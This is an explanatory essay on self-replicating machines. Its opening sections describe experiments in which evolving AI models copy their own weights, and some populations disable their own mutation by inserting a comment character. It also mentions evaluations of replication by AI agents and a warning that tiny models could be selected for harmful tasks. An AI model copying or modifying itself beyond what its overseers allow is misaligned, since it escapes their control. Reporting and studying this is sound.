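In the game, the controller has to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. It improved quickly because its genome included a device that varied only the controller's 64 letters, about four per offspring, and left the copying code alone. But selection depended only on the score, and the device could also mutate. In generation 97, a mutation left the device unable to write three of the twelve letters it used.

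These results support von Neumann's point that a replicator can lose its useful by-product and still reproduce. A lineage of lunar factories could likewise lose the ability to make goods if its owners tracked only the number of new factories. The game-playing ability survived because Hintze's software tested it in every generation. Such testing would be hard to arrange for machines nobody can reach.

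### How a lineage can stop evolving

In the second method, the weights are the genome. The model outputs a program that copies its weight file and changes a few weights at random. Copying a file takes far less computation than training a new model, so Hintze could run 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The task was again to play the block game.

None of the populations came close to a perfect score. On average, the models that could still reproduce improved from 50 per cent to between 57 and 60 per cent, then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, each of the 10,761 weights had one chance in 10,000 of changing, so an offspring had about one changed weight on average. Most of these populations died out. Hintze calls this a mutational meltdown, in which mutations that break the replicator build up faster than selection removes them. Most mutations that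 affected the output damaged the copying code, which made up far more of the output than the controller did.

Twelve populations at this rate survived because they stopped mutating. Changes in their weights had led the models to write a "#" in the line of code that altered the weights. The computer ignores anything after that sign on a line, so the program still copied the weight file but no longer changed it. This happened independently in each population. For 20 generations, every offspring had the same weights as its parent.

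The change that stopped mutation spread because it protected offspring from harmful mutations. If mutation ruins 5 per cent of the offspring in the rest of the population, a lineage without mutation gains on the others by a factor of 1/0.95 per generation, which compounds to a hundredfold advantage in about 90 generations. Once that lineage has taken over, every copy is the same, so selection can no longer change the population. Living things also tend to evolve lower mutation rates, but chance and the resources needed for accurate copying keep those rates above zero, whereas the rate for a program on an ordinary computer can fall to zero.

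Hintze tried to prevent this by giving no offspring to any model identical to its parent. All 80 populations under this rule died out, either from harmful mutations or because too few offspring differed from their parents. Hintze leaves open whether a better design could avoid both outcomes. The device that varied only the controller had worked well in the earlier experiment, so keeping mutations away from the copying code may help.

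Large AI models could copy their weight files exactly from the start. Evaluations of replication by current AI agents have mostly tested this kind of copying, which Hintze classes as replication without evolution. Hintze thinks today's large models need too much computing power to spread easily in secret, although better hardware and software may change this. Tiny models need little enough computing power that people can evolve them now, and Hintze warns that somebody could select them for a harmful task instead of a game.

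A larger model could also reproduce by training a new model on text it generates. Hintze tested this with a model of 600 million weights. After training on 2 billion tokens (word fragments), which took about two days on a rented processor, the offspring copied the genome almost perfectly. On standard tests, however, it had only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. Hintze measured just one generation of this kind but expects each further one to lose more. Later generations could therefore still copy the genome well but lose most of the abilities that made the first model useful.

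Another possible method is to copy the weights exactly and then train the copy further on a collection of texts that it inherits and varies. Nobody appears to have tested the whole process. It would resemble Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life. According to *More Recent Developments*, Richard Laing showed in the 1970s that simple simulated machines could evolve in this way if they reproduced by inspecting their own bodies. Unlike von Neumann's replicator, a physical machine that copied its own body could pass on damage such as a bent gripper, along with any improvements.

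Builders can therefore strongly influence whether their machines will evolve by choosing how the machines copy themselves. They could not turn off mutation in physical machines with a single character, but error-correcting codes could make changes to a stored description very rare. Exact copying would not have stopped the Morris worm from overloading the network, because the overload happened when all the copies followed the one-in-seven rule that Morris had written. Even if a replicator never mutates, its builders have to get the limit on its numbers right the first time, since every copy will inherit their mistake.

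## Interstellar probes and the dispute between Tipler and Sagan

A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them to other stars. Its makers would lose most of their control at launch, because a radio command takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star. The probe would also need full closure, because nobody could deliver vitamin parts, the ones it cannot make itself, to billions of destinations. Nobody has come close to building one, but astronomers have argued about such probes since 1980, mainly because none has been found in the solar system. Some think this lack of evidence shows that humanity is alone in the galaxy.

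### Why copying suits exploration

In 1960 the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell suggested that a civilization might look for others by sending robot probes to wait near promising stars. A probe that picked up local radio signals would repeat them to the senders to show that it was there. According to *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980), Bracewell thought that radio was the better method if civilizations were about 10 light years apart, that probes were better at about 100 light years, and that contact would be practically impossible at 1,000 light years.

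Bracewell's probes do not copy themselves, so to put one at each of the galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars, the makers would have to build, fuel and launch 100 billion of them from home. If the probes can replicate, the makers build only the first few, and later generations are made from the metal and fuel at the stars they reach. A civilization has no other use for the asteroids around an uninhabited star it has never visited. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, considers this advantage too large for an advanced civilization to ignore.

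The idea of a self-reproducing spacecraft goes back to the physicist J. D. Bernal in 1929. According to *More Recent Developments*, Michael Arbib revived it in the 1970s with more emphasis on exponential growth.

### Freitas's design

Freitas based his probe on Daedalus, a fusion-powered ship that members of the British Interplanetary Society had designed to fly past Barnard's star, six light years away. He roughly doubled the payload and added a much larger first stage, because his probe had to stop when it arrived. It would weigh 10.7 million tonnes with fuel and 560,000 tonnes without.

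The probe would accelerate for 4 years to 12 per cent of the speed of light, coast for 43 years and brake for another 4. It would then orbit a small moon of a giant planet and land a seed of 443 tonnes. Over the next 500 years, the seed would grow into a factory of 346,000 tonnes, which would build one new probe every 500 years. The replication time is about a thousand years. This is cautious compared with the estimate for the lunar factory, because the seed has to double in mass only about every 52 years, while the NASA team assumed that a factory could copy itself in one year.

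The fuel would come from robot factories floating in the giant planet's atmosphere. Freitas calculated that about 21 of them would have to work continuously for 500 years to fuel one probe. Since each would last about 19 years, the main factory would have to build 560 in all.

Mining would be harder. Freitas and Merkle note that the probe's inventory covers 84 elements, while the lunar factory used 18. By Freitas's figures, the probe factory would process about 60 billion tonnes of ore per probe, or 108,000 kilograms for each kilogram of the probe without its fuel, compared with 45 kilograms per kilogram for the lunar factory. Molybdenum makes up less than two parts per million of the ore but accounts for two-thirds of the digging, so a substitute for it would greatly reduce the amount of ore needed.

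Freitas meant the design to show that such a probe was plausible, not as a blueprint. He estimated most of the masses by scaling up Daedalus. To allow for wear, he took the rate of spare parts planned for a 50-year mission and extended it to 500 years, which gives spares equal to 45 per cent of the factory's mass. Marinko's objection about ageing applies here, because parts may not keep failing at the same rate for centuries.

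### Tipler's argument

In 1975 the astronomer Michael Hart called the absence of intelligent visitors on Earth "Fact A" and argued that it needed an explanation. The problem is usually known as the Fermi paradox, after Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. The galaxy seems to have had plenty of time to produce civilizations that could reach Earth, but people see no sign of them.

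Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist then at Berkeley, used self-replicating probes to turn this puzzle into a proof, as he saw it, that no other civilization of the kind exists in the galaxy. His 1980 paper, which also appeared in Catalan as *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (Tipler, 1981), goes through these steps:

1. A species that can send radio messages between stars has rockets at least as good as those of 1980. It will also soon have computers good enough for a universal constructor with roughly human intelligence. Tipler relied on experts who expected people to build one within a century.
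2. The species sends a few of these machines to nearby stars.
3. Each machine finds asteroids or comets, copies itself and its rocket, and sends the copies on to the next stars. Once it has made enough copies, it starts to explore.
4. The process repeats until there are machines at every star, even if the species that started it has died out.
5. This takes at most 300 million years, and the galaxy is more than ten billion years old. Machines from any species that started early enough would already be here.
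6. They are not here, so no such species has existed.

Tipler argued that the first probes could be launched cheaply. A chemical rocket could leave the solar system at about 90 kilometres a second, or 0.0003 of the speed of light, by passing close to Jupiter and the Sun. He estimated that three such probes would cost about $3 billion, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme. A nuclear-powered ship of the best design then available would have cost about as much as the United States produced in a year, and a version of Daedalus able to stop at its destination would have cost about a hundred times that. The makers would save money by accepting a journey of more than ten thousand years, after which the chemical probes could build faster ships from local materials.

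The time needed to cross the galaxy depends on the average distance between stars *d*, the probe's speed *v* and the building time *t*. If the galaxy is *D* across and the probes spread one star at a time, it is

(*D*/*d*) × (*d*/*v* + *t*)

With stars 5 light years apart and a galaxy 100,000 light years across, the probes need about 20,000 steps to cross it. The first two rows of the table show Tipler's results, and the last two show the same formula applied to Freitas's probe.

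| Probe | Speed (fraction of light speed) | Building time at each star | Time to cross the galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tipler's chemical rocket | 0.0003 | Short compared with the flight | 300 million years |
| Tipler's fast probe | 0.05 | 100 years | 4 million years |
| Freitas's probe | 0.12 | 1,000 years | 21 million years |
| Freitas's probe, building ten times more slowly | 0.12 | 10,000 years | 200 million years |

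Even very slow probes would spread through the galaxy in a small fraction of its age, so Tipler's argument does not depend on optimistic engineering figures. It does require probes that can copy themselves reliably for roughly 20,000 generations. Jones (2017), in *Practical Von Neumann Machines and the Fermi Paradox*, complains that scholars generally ignore how hard such machines would be to design, build and operate.

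Tipler also estimated how likely a star is to produce a civilization that sends out probes. About 100 billion stars are old enough for such a civilization's probes to have reached the Earth, and apparently none did. He inferred that the chance for any one star is at most about one in 100 billion, which allows for roughly one such civilization in the galaxy, our own. This estimate assumes that conditions for life have stayed much the same throughout the galaxy's history. The astronomer Milan Ćirković has questioned that assumption, according to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026). If gamma-ray bursts sterilised planets across the galaxy in the past, other civilizations may have had no more time to develop than humanity has.

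Tipler admitted that the evidence was not completely conclusive, since advanced visitors could hide if they wished. But he thought believing in such hidden visitors was little different from believing that UFOs are alien spacecraft.

### Sagan and Newman's reply

The astronomer Carl Sagan and William Newman answered Tipler in 1983 with *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. The title refers to their complaint that Tipler had treated humanity as unique, although astronomers had repeatedly found that the Earth has no special position. They accepted that self-replicating probes could fill the galaxy, and argued that this was why nobody would build them.

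According to Wiley, Sagan and Newman argued that a mutation might lead self-replicating probes to destroy their makers' home world. It might also remove the limit on copying, after which the probes would turn all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. Sagan and Newman expected prudent civilizations to foresee this danger, refrain from building such probes, and destroy any that others had built.

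Others had raised similar fears. Freeman Dyson wrote in the 1960s of "a cancer of purposeless technological exploitation" that astronomers ought to be able to see, according to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012). In March 1982 *Physics Today* printed letters about Tipler's argument. According to a summary in Science Frontiers, some of the writers warned that radiation in space could alter the machines' programs and objectives, or that the machines might turn on people as competitors for energy and materials.

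The amount of matter that self-replicating probes would consume depends heavily on whether they stop copying themselves. The galaxy's stars weigh about 2 × 10^41 kilograms, and Freitas's probe weighs about 10^10. If every probe made two more and the machines could use any kind of matter, about 104 doublings would be enough to consume all the stars. At a thousand years each, that would take 104,000 years, so the probes would be limited mainly by how fast they could travel. But if the copying stopped when there was one probe at each star, all 100 billion probes would weigh about 10^21 kilograms, roughly a seventieth of the mass of the Moon.

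Sagan and Newman feared the first case, while Tipler described the second. Centauri Dreams points out that Sagan and Newman also assumed a much higher rate of replication than Tipler had.

Tipler had already considered in his 1980 paper that a species might fear losing control of its probes, and he gave three answers. First, the makers could integrate the controlling program so closely with the rest of the probe's programming that any copy without it would fail to reproduce. Second, the probes could found colonies of the makers' own species, which would destroy any probe that escaped control. Both measures would reduce the risk without removing it, and the second requires the colonists to be stronger than the runaway probes they meet. Third, the makers might not mind losing control. Tipler thought that a machine with human intelligence would be a person made of metal, and that a civilization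 that had overcome racism would recognise its right to freedom. This could reconcile the makers to the loss of control, but it would not protect anyone else the machines might meet.

### Whether every civilization would refrain

Sagan and Newman's explanation works only if no civilization sends out self-replicating probes. The scientist and novelist David Brin used the term "non-exclusiveness" for the principle that alien species will not all behave alike. As Centauri Dreams notes, a single civilization that sent out such probes would be enough to put them at every star.

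Suppose that 10,000 civilizations have been able to build such probes, which is near the bottom of the usual range that Wiley reports for the number of civilizations that have ever arisen. If each independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of refraining, the chance that all of them refrain is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005

or about one in 22,000. For an even chance that nobody builds the probes, each civilization would have to refrain with a probability of about 99.993 per cent. People have not been nearly so careful with their own dangerous inventions. They built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons although they knew what a large war would do.

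The calculation treats each decision as independent, which may be unfair to Sagan and Newman. If replicators are very dangerous, every civilization could reach that conclusion from its own experiments. GPS Daily's *Are Self Replicating Starships Practical* quotes Jones as suggesting that extraterrestrials might develop the same fears as people and avoid using such machines. If the galaxy had only ten civilizations, a 99.9 per cent chance of each one refraining would also make it likely that all of them did.

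Civilizations might also enforce the rule on one another. To prevent launches throughout the galaxy, the enforcers would need to watch billions of stars and act quickly when they saw a probe. The obvious way to do this is with self-replicating probes of their own, but then they would be taking the risk they were trying to prevent. One reader of Centauri Dreams, for example, imagined a civilization that releases a carefully designed replicator to destroy careless ones and their makers. The enforcers could instead intervene only near home, but that would not prevent launches elsewhere.

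A different explanation is that civilizations die before they can build probes. Tipler replied that if they all lasted less than a century after inventing radio, the galaxy would contain only about ten at a time, even by Sagan's optimistic figures, and these would usually be too far apart to communicate. If they lasted longer, some would have time to build probes.

Universal restraint therefore seems unlikely if civilizations are common, and it explains little if they are rare. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, also considers Sagan's reply weak, because a social explanation cannot apply to every civilization at all times. However, Ellery's argument that other civilizations should have built probes by now starts from the claim that humans will soon build them, and nobody has yet made a machine that can produce its own processors from raw rock.

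### Wiley's comparison with cancer

Wiley accepts that a probe could turn into something like a cancer, but thinks Sagan and Newman greatly exaggerated the risk. To fill the galaxy, probes have to copy themselves about once for each star, or 10^11 times. The cells of a human body divide about 10^16 times in a lifetime, yet many people never develop a malignant tumour, even though the body's defences evolved without foresight. Since the probes make only 1/100,000 as many copies, Wiley puts the risk of a galactic cancer at about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer. He thinks good engineering could reduce it by many more orders of magnitude.

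The step from numbers of copies to risk needs a formula. If each copying has an independent chance *p* of starting a runaway line, the chance that at least one starts in *n* copyings is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

When *np* is small, this is close to *np*, so a hundred thousand times fewer copies mean a hundred thousand times less risk. If 40 per cent of people develop cancer at some point, roughly the American figure, then *p* is about 5 × 10^-17 per cell division. With the same *p*, the chance of a runaway among 10^11 probes is about 5 in a million.

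The comparison does not show that probes would have the same *p*. If one copying in a billion produced a runaway, the first wave would include about a hundred of them. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent, the chance per copying would have to be below 10^-13. Copying a probe also involves much more than dividing a cell, since the machine has to build and run a large factory for centuries.

Cancer risk does not follow the number of cell divisions from one mammal species to another. The epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out in the 1970s that a person has about a thousand times as many cells as a mouse and lives about thirty times as long, but people are not thousands of times more likely to get cancer. Larger animals appear to have evolved better defences. Someone who applied Wiley's method using only human data would expect cancer to be extremely rare in mice, but laboratory mice often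 get it.

Wiley's best reason to expect a low *p* is that computers are so accurate. A computer refreshes every bit of its main memory many times a second, and the world's computers do this with hardly any uncorrected errors. A probe could check its stored description just as reliably. But accurate copying would not help if the original instructions were flawed, as the Morris worm's were. All the probes would then share the flaw, and the chance of a runaway would not depend on how many times they copied themselves.

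The figure of 10^11 also assumes that copying ends after the first wave, but probes wear out, and a civilization may send more than one expedition. Freitas's factory could go on building a probe every 500 years. After 50 million years, 10^11 such factories would have built about as many probes as there are cell divisions in a human life. The table compares several possibilities.

| Copying in the galaxy | Total copyings | Compared with one human life |
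|---|---|---|
| One wave, then none | 10^11 | 1/100,000 |
| One wave, then each probe replaced every 10,000 years for a billion years | 10^16 | Equal |
| 10^11 of Freitas's factories, each building one probe every 500 years for a billion years | 2 × 10^17 | 20 times as many |
| Wiley's highest estimate for all expeditions by all civilizations | 10^22 | A million times as many |

The last row comes from another part of Wiley's paper, where he estimates that between 100 and 10^11 probes should have reached each star if civilizations are as common as many astronomers have supposed. He uses this estimate to show how puzzling the absence of probes is. But that many probes would also have to be copied many more times than those of a single expedition, so his reassurance about one expedition does not extend to a galaxy with many.

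Another difference is that a cell has outside checks close by. Neighbouring cells send signals that restrain growth, and the immune system kills many abnormal cells that don't destroy themselves. A probe could have similar internal checks, and the first machine in a system could inspect its offspring. But if that first machine were defective, the nearest help might be five light years away. A warning would take five years to arrive, and a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take another fifty. In those 55 years, runaways that grew at the rate of Freitas's seed would roughly double. If they doubled every year, as in the NASA study, they would double 55 times unless they ran out of material first.

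A runaway probe could also do wider harm than a cancer. Most cancers die with their host, and only a few pass between animals such as dogs or Tasmanian devils, but a probe could travel to other stars. Even a risk of 5 in a million might therefore be too high for a civilization that cared about everyone else in the galaxy.

Wiley also suspects that the two sides had different machines in mind. Sagan and Newman imagined a reckless civilization slightly ahead of ours that added replication to an ordinary probe, while Tipler's supporters imagine a civilization at least a thousand years ahead, with probes intelligent enough to notice and stop a dangerous copy. But Wiley estimates that self-replicating probes should be feasible 200 to 500 years after a civilization acquires advanced technology, and that humans are about 100 years into that period. By these estimates, the first builders could be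 only 100 to 400 years ahead of us, and their probes could already be traveling before wiser civilizations might build better ones.

### Deadly probes

Wiley leaves aside probes made hostile on purpose, because neither side in the debate was arguing about them. His estimate covers only accidents. If even one civilization in 10,000 built deliberately hostile probes, they would be a much greater danger than an accident with odds of a few in a million.

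Brin discussed "deadly probes" in 1983, the year of Sagan and Newman's reply. The idea is also called the berserker hypothesis, after Fred Saberhagen's stories about machines that exterminate life. In a passage that a reader of Centauri Dreams quotes, Brin explained that people would hear no alien radio traffic "because all were killed shortly after discovering radio". Like Tipler's argument, the hypothesis requires only one civilization to have launched probes, whereas Sagan and Newman's argument requires every civilization to have been careful.

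Humanity's survival is limited evidence against hostile probes. Suppose a hostile probe waits *d* light years away and sets off at a tenth of the speed of light as soon as it detects radio signals. The signals take *d* years to reach it and the probe takes 10*d* years to arrive, so the attack comes after 11*d* years. People have been transmitting strong signals for about ninety years, which rules out a probe of this kind within about eight light years. If such probes had occupied every star system, including this one, they should have attacked by now. Probes that are more distant, travel more slowly or wait for a later sign of technology could still attack.

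The hypothesis also has to explain why the probes left the Earth alone for so long. Oxygen has been a sign of life here for more than two billion years, and a maker who feared future rivals would have found microbes easier to destroy than a civilization. Probes that kill only radio users would fit the evidence better, but that change adjusts the hypothesis to match what people already know.

Hostile probes would also have to remain hostile as they reproduced. Killing is a by-product in von Neumann's sense, so a lineage could lose this behavior and keep reproducing. The makers would therefore need very accurate copying to keep the weapon a threat across the whole galaxy. This makes a lasting population of deadly probes harder to create than a single one, though a lineage could destroy many civilizations before it stopped killing.

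### What the lack of visible probes can show

Astronomers have searched only a small part of the solar system for probes. Ellery reports that cameras in lunar orbit have mapped the Moon at a resolution of half a metre without finding an alien object, although nobody has explored its lava tubes. Telescopes have found nothing at the points near the Earth and Moon where a probe could stay with little effort. Much less is known about the asteroid belt, where around 10,000 carbon-rich asteroids are candidate sites. A camera would need a resolution of about 10 centimetres to show human-scale objects there. Although Ellery takes Tipler's side, he acknowledges that nobody has mapped the solar system well enough to rule out probes.

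The absence of runaway replicators is much better established than the absence of quiet probes. Machines that kept copying themselves would have dismantled the asteroids, and probably the planets too, and the damage would be obvious even without a telescope. In a 1983 paper quoted by Centauri Dreams, Freitas argued that the observations rule out only civilizations with "rapacious, cancer-like, exploitative, highly-observable technology". Probes that made a few copies and stopped could have reached every star without anyone on Earth noticing.

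The absence of runaway probes is evidence that self-replicating probes are safe only if many have been launched, and nobody knows how many expeditions there have been. If 1,000 expeditions had filled the galaxy and each had a 0.3 per cent chance of producing a runaway, the chance that none did would be only about 5 per cent. People who knew that all 1,000 had gone well could therefore conclude that the risk per expedition was probably lower than 0.3 per cent. If Tipler is right, there were no expeditions, so the absence of runaways is no evidence about how dangerous a probe would be. The same is true if, as Sagan and Newman suggest, everyone was too frightened to try.

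The evidence suggests that self-replicating probes are unlikely to be both common and dangerous, but they may still be one or the other. Even this limit is weaker than it looks, because nobody could gather this evidence on a planet that the machines had destroyed. Runaway machines that started recently or far away could also have had too little time to affect Earth.

An abandoned probe would be much better evidence. Ellery recommends looking for signs of past mining on asteroids, such as unusual amounts of clay left as waste. Freitas's factory would dig up about 20 cubic kilometres of rock for each new probe, which should leave a visible pit on a small moon or asteroid. An inactive factory beside such a pit would show that somebody had taken the risk of building self-replicating probes and that, at least in this system, the copying had stopped.

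## Whether probes would fail, mutate or prey on one another

Wiley's comparison with cancer used the total number of copyings, about 10^11 for one wave of probes. That is the right number for rare accidents, because every copying is another chance for one. Errors that build up from parent to offspring depend instead on the number of successive copyings, meaning how many generations separate a probe from the first one its makers launched. If every probe makes one copy and both then go on copying, 37 generations produce enough probes for every star:

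2^37 ≈ 1.4 × 10^11

Probes would soon run out of unvisited stars nearby, and only probes at the edge of the explored region could reach new ones. If each generation travels 10 light years, crossing a galaxy 100,000 light years wide takes about 10,000 generations.

The difference matters greatly if accuracy declines. Suppose each copy keeps 99.9 per cent of its parent's accuracy. The share left after *n* copyings is 0.999^*n*, which is 96 per cent after 37 copyings and about 0.005 per cent after 10,000. The table shows how this share depends on the length of each hop for probes that, like Freitas's, fly at 12 per cent of the speed of light.

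| Length of each hop | Flight time per hop | Successive copyings to cross the galaxy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 light years | 42 years | 20,000 | 0.0000002% |
| 10 light years | 83 years | 10,000 | 0.005% |
| 100 light years | 830 years | 1,000 | 37% |
| 2,700 light years | 22,500 years | 37 | 96% |

Makers could therefore reduce the amount of copying by sending each probe further. But a probe on a longer flight has more time to wear out before it arrives, and Marinko points out that probes have to replicate faster than they decay.

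The example assumes that every copy inherits all of its parent's inaccuracy and adds some of its own. The main question about the next model is whether real machines would behave this way.

### Kowald's error catastrophe

NASA's Dawn spacecraft reached Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt, in 2015 and found bright spots, but they were probably ice and salt. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, proposes that self-replicating probes never get this far because each generation is built less well than the one before.

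Kowald, who works on ageing, took the idea from cell biology. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, including those used to build new ribosomes. An inaccurate ribosome makes faulty parts, and ribosomes with faulty parts may be even less accurate. Biologists who modelled this process in the 1970s found that below a critical accuracy, each generation of ribosomes is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins, which is called an error catastrophe. Above that threshold, where living cells normally stay, the error rate settles at a steady level.

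A probe's machine tools also have to build their own successors. Small errors in cutting, weighing, soldering and welding produce slightly worse tools, which make still worse ones. Kowald stresses that this can happen "without a single bit being changed" in the probe's computers. Kriegman's balls of frog cells may have declined in a similar way. Smaller parents apparently gathered smaller piles of cells, and this did not require any change in their DNA.

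Kowald acknowledges that engineers know too little about self-replicating machines to model them realistically, so he uses a toy model. A perfect probe has a functional status *S* of 1, and each copy keeps a fraction *q* of its parent's. After *n* generations,

*S*(*n*) = *q*^*n*

A less functional probe also takes longer to copy itself. Its replication time is

*T*(*n*) = *k* / [*S*(*n*) − *m*]

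where *m* is the status at which copying stops altogether and *k* sets the overall speed. As *S* falls towards *m*, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the replication time grows without limit.

Kowald chose *q* = 0.95, *m* = 0.1 and *k* = 425, which makes the first replication time 500 years. The replication time rises to about 91,000 years by generation 44, and generation 45 falls below the breakdown level. He assumed that stars are 5 light years apart and that probes fly at 1 per cent of the speed of light. The probes then take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light years and 114,000 years to cover the next 100, and they never get beyond 225 light years. Without any decline, they would cover 225 light years in 45,000 years.

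The 5 per cent loss is only an example, and the result depends heavily on it. Copying stops when *q*^*n* falls to *m*, so the number of generations is ln *m* / ln *q*.

| Function kept at each copying | Generations before copying stops | Distance reached |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45 | 225 light years |
| 99% | 230 | 1,150 light years |
| 99.9% | 2,300 | 11,500 light years |
| 99.99% | 23,000 | 115,000 light years |

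In the last case, the probes could cross the whole galaxy before they failed. With Kowald's other values unchanged, the crossing would take about 63 million years, still a small fraction of the galaxy's age.

The toy model also leaves out the threshold that the biologists found. Its probes decline for every *q* below 1, however accurate they are, whereas ribosomes above the critical accuracy don't decline. Kowald admits that engineers could in principle build a probe above the threshold, but argues that nobody would want to, because even makers who lived for a few thousand years would gain little from discoveries that arrived tens of thousands of years later. High accuracy also takes time, because the probe has to inspect more parts, reject more of them and build more testing equipment. Very low accuracy makes copying slow or impossible, so the fastest design lies in between, at a point Kowald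 places below the threshold.

Kowald supports this with a sketch of the trade-off but gives no figures, so the fastest design might just as well lie above the threshold. Accurate parts can also save time, since they fit together without rework. Like Sagan and Newman's explanation, Kowald's has to apply to every civilization. But a civilization that wanted a permanent network of probes, perhaps to prepare for the death of its star, would have a reason to build in the extra accuracy.

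Probes could fill the galaxy even if every lineage were short-lived, provided enough civilizations launched them. If the galaxy is a disc 1,000 light years thick, its volume equals that of about 165,000 spheres with a radius of 225 light years. Ten thousand civilizations, each filling one sphere, could cover at most 6 per cent of the galaxy, so it wouldn't be surprising if their probes had all missed the Earth. Ten million would cover nearly all of it many times over. Wiley found estimates of between 300 and 10 billion for the number of civilizations that have ever arisen, so Kowald's explanation works only towards the lower end of that range.

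### Whether an exact description protects the hardware

Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, replies that error-correcting codes would preserve a probe's "genetic integrity" and so eliminate the error catastrophe. But these codes protect the stored description, and Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, describes them as working at the "genetic (memory) level". Kowald's problem arises after a machine has read its instructions correctly, when a worn tool carries them out badly, as when a loose lathe cuts a shaft too thick.

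The reply addresses a different error catastrophe from Kowald's. *Hypercycle*, an article on the origin of life, describes one in which replicating molecules lose the information they carry. If each letter has a probability *u* of being copied wrongly, a copy of *L* letters is perfect with probability (1 − *u*)^*L*, so a message much longer than 1/*u* letters almost always picks up errors. Better codes solve this problem, but they would help with Kowald's only indirectly, by keeping the correct dimensions and test procedures available to every generation.

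Cotler and colleagues note that if a cellular automaton corrected every error on its grid, von Neumann's replicator would survive, but this would not show that the replicator itself could deal with errors. A probe's surroundings do not repair its bearings and furnaces, so the probe has to find and correct their faults with its own equipment.

Ellery does address the hardware in his next sentence. He writes that precision measurement and calibration "may" preserve the accuracy of manufacturing from one generation to the next. A simple model shows what they would have to achieve. Suppose a perfect machine builds offspring with an error of *f*, and an imperfect machine also passes on a fraction *h* of its own error. The next generation's error is then

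*e*′ = *f* + *he*

If *h* is below 1, the error settles at *f*/(1 − *h*). With *f* at 1 per cent, it settles at 2 per cent when *h* is 0.5 and at 10 per cent when *h* is 0.9. When *h* is 1, the error rises by a percentage point every generation. Good calibration reduces *h* because it compares the offspring's parts with a standard instead of with the parent.

For some properties, a probe could clearly make accurate gauges without copying its parent's. Nineteenth-century engineers made flat reference plates without a flat plate to start from, by scraping three plates against one another in pairs until all of them matched. A probe could measure length by the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, which is the same at every star. If each new gauge were instead copied from the parent's with a random error of about one micrometre, the errors would typically add up to about 100 micrometres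 after 10,000 copyings, roughly the width of a hair. If the errors always went in the same direction, they would add up to a centimetre. Gauges checked against light would stay within about a micrometre.

A probe would also have to check purity, hardness and electrical behaviour using instruments that earlier generations had built. Nobody has tested whether a complete set of machine tools can make these checks while rebuilding itself. Ellery's argument from calibration is more convincing than his argument from codes, but it is still a proposal.

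Kowald's formula also gives every probe in a generation the same quality. If some copies turned out better than others, a parent could test several and launch only the best.

### Predators among the probes

A probe whose stored description has changed might still be able to copy itself. In a 2005 review of astrobiology, Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that some mutant probes would prey on the others. According to Wiley, they expected the mutants to stop exploring and hunt the original probes. A food web might develop, with probes eating one another in one part of the galaxy and hardly any left to explore the rest.

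Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, thinks that cannibalising another probe would probably take less energy than any other way of making a copy. A captured probe already contains all the necessary elements in refined form, so a predator would not have to dig up huge quantities of ore, as Freitas's factory would.

Wiley objects that predators have to catch their prey. One probe can't easily chase another through interstellar space at a tenth of the speed of light, so predators could attack only when the prey stopped at a star to copy itself, and the predators would have to stop and copy themselves too. The original probes would also be moving away from home in all directions. A predator that appeared east of the home world couldn't catch the probes travelling west before they reached the far edge of the galaxy. Predators that copied themselves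 less often might overtake some of the prey, but Wiley argues that they could do this in only one direction.

This conclusion depends on the predators advancing no faster than their prey. Suppose that probes need 83 years to fly 10 light years and another 1,000 years to copy themselves at each star. If salvaged parts let a predator copy itself in 500 years, its descendants would advance almost 1.9 times as fast. The descendants of a predator that appeared 10,000 light years from home could then catch the front in every direction by the time the front was 33,000 light years out. They would need enough defenceless prey along the way. Wiley's objection is therefore strong against predators no faster than the original probes, but weaker if eating probes saves a lot of time.

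Wiley concedes that even slow predators could leave a "predator shadow", a region beyond the place where they first appeared that the original probes never reach. If enough predators arose independently around the home world, they could surround the original probes completely. But probes from other civilizations could visit the regions left empty, and a handful of civilizations might be enough to cover them. He also doubts that predatory mutations would be common enough to surround the original probes, given how accurately computers can copy data.

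### Forgan's simulation

Duncan Forgan, an astronomer at the University of St Andrews, simulated what would happen once predators existed. He used the Lotka-Volterra equations, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed independently in the early twentieth century. According to *The role of mathematical modelling in understanding prokaryotic predation*, Volterra's work was inspired by catches of fish in the Adriatic. If *R* is the number of prey probes at a star and *P* is the number of predators, Forgan's version is

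d*R*/d*t* = *bR*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *kRP* − outflow + inflow

d*P*/d*t* = *cRP* − *mP* − outflow + inflow

The terms have the following meanings:

- *bR*(1 − *R*/*K*) is the growth of the prey, which slows as their number approaches *K*, the most that the star system can support.
- *kRP* is the rate at which predators destroy prey. It is proportional to both populations because more of either means more encounters.
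- *cRP* is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into new predators.
- *mP* is the rate at which predators fail.
- The outflow and inflow are probes leaving for neighbouring stars and arriving from them. Their number depends on how many probes each star has, how fast they travel and how far apart the stars are.

Forgan placed 500 stars between about 23,000 and 33,000 light years from the centre of the galaxy. He joined them in a network that connects every star with the shortest total length of links. In the main run, one star began with 1,800 prey and 1,000 predators, and the others were empty. He set *b* = 0.6, *k* = 1.33, *K* = 20, *c* = 1 and *m* = 1, counting probes in thousands and time in millions of years.

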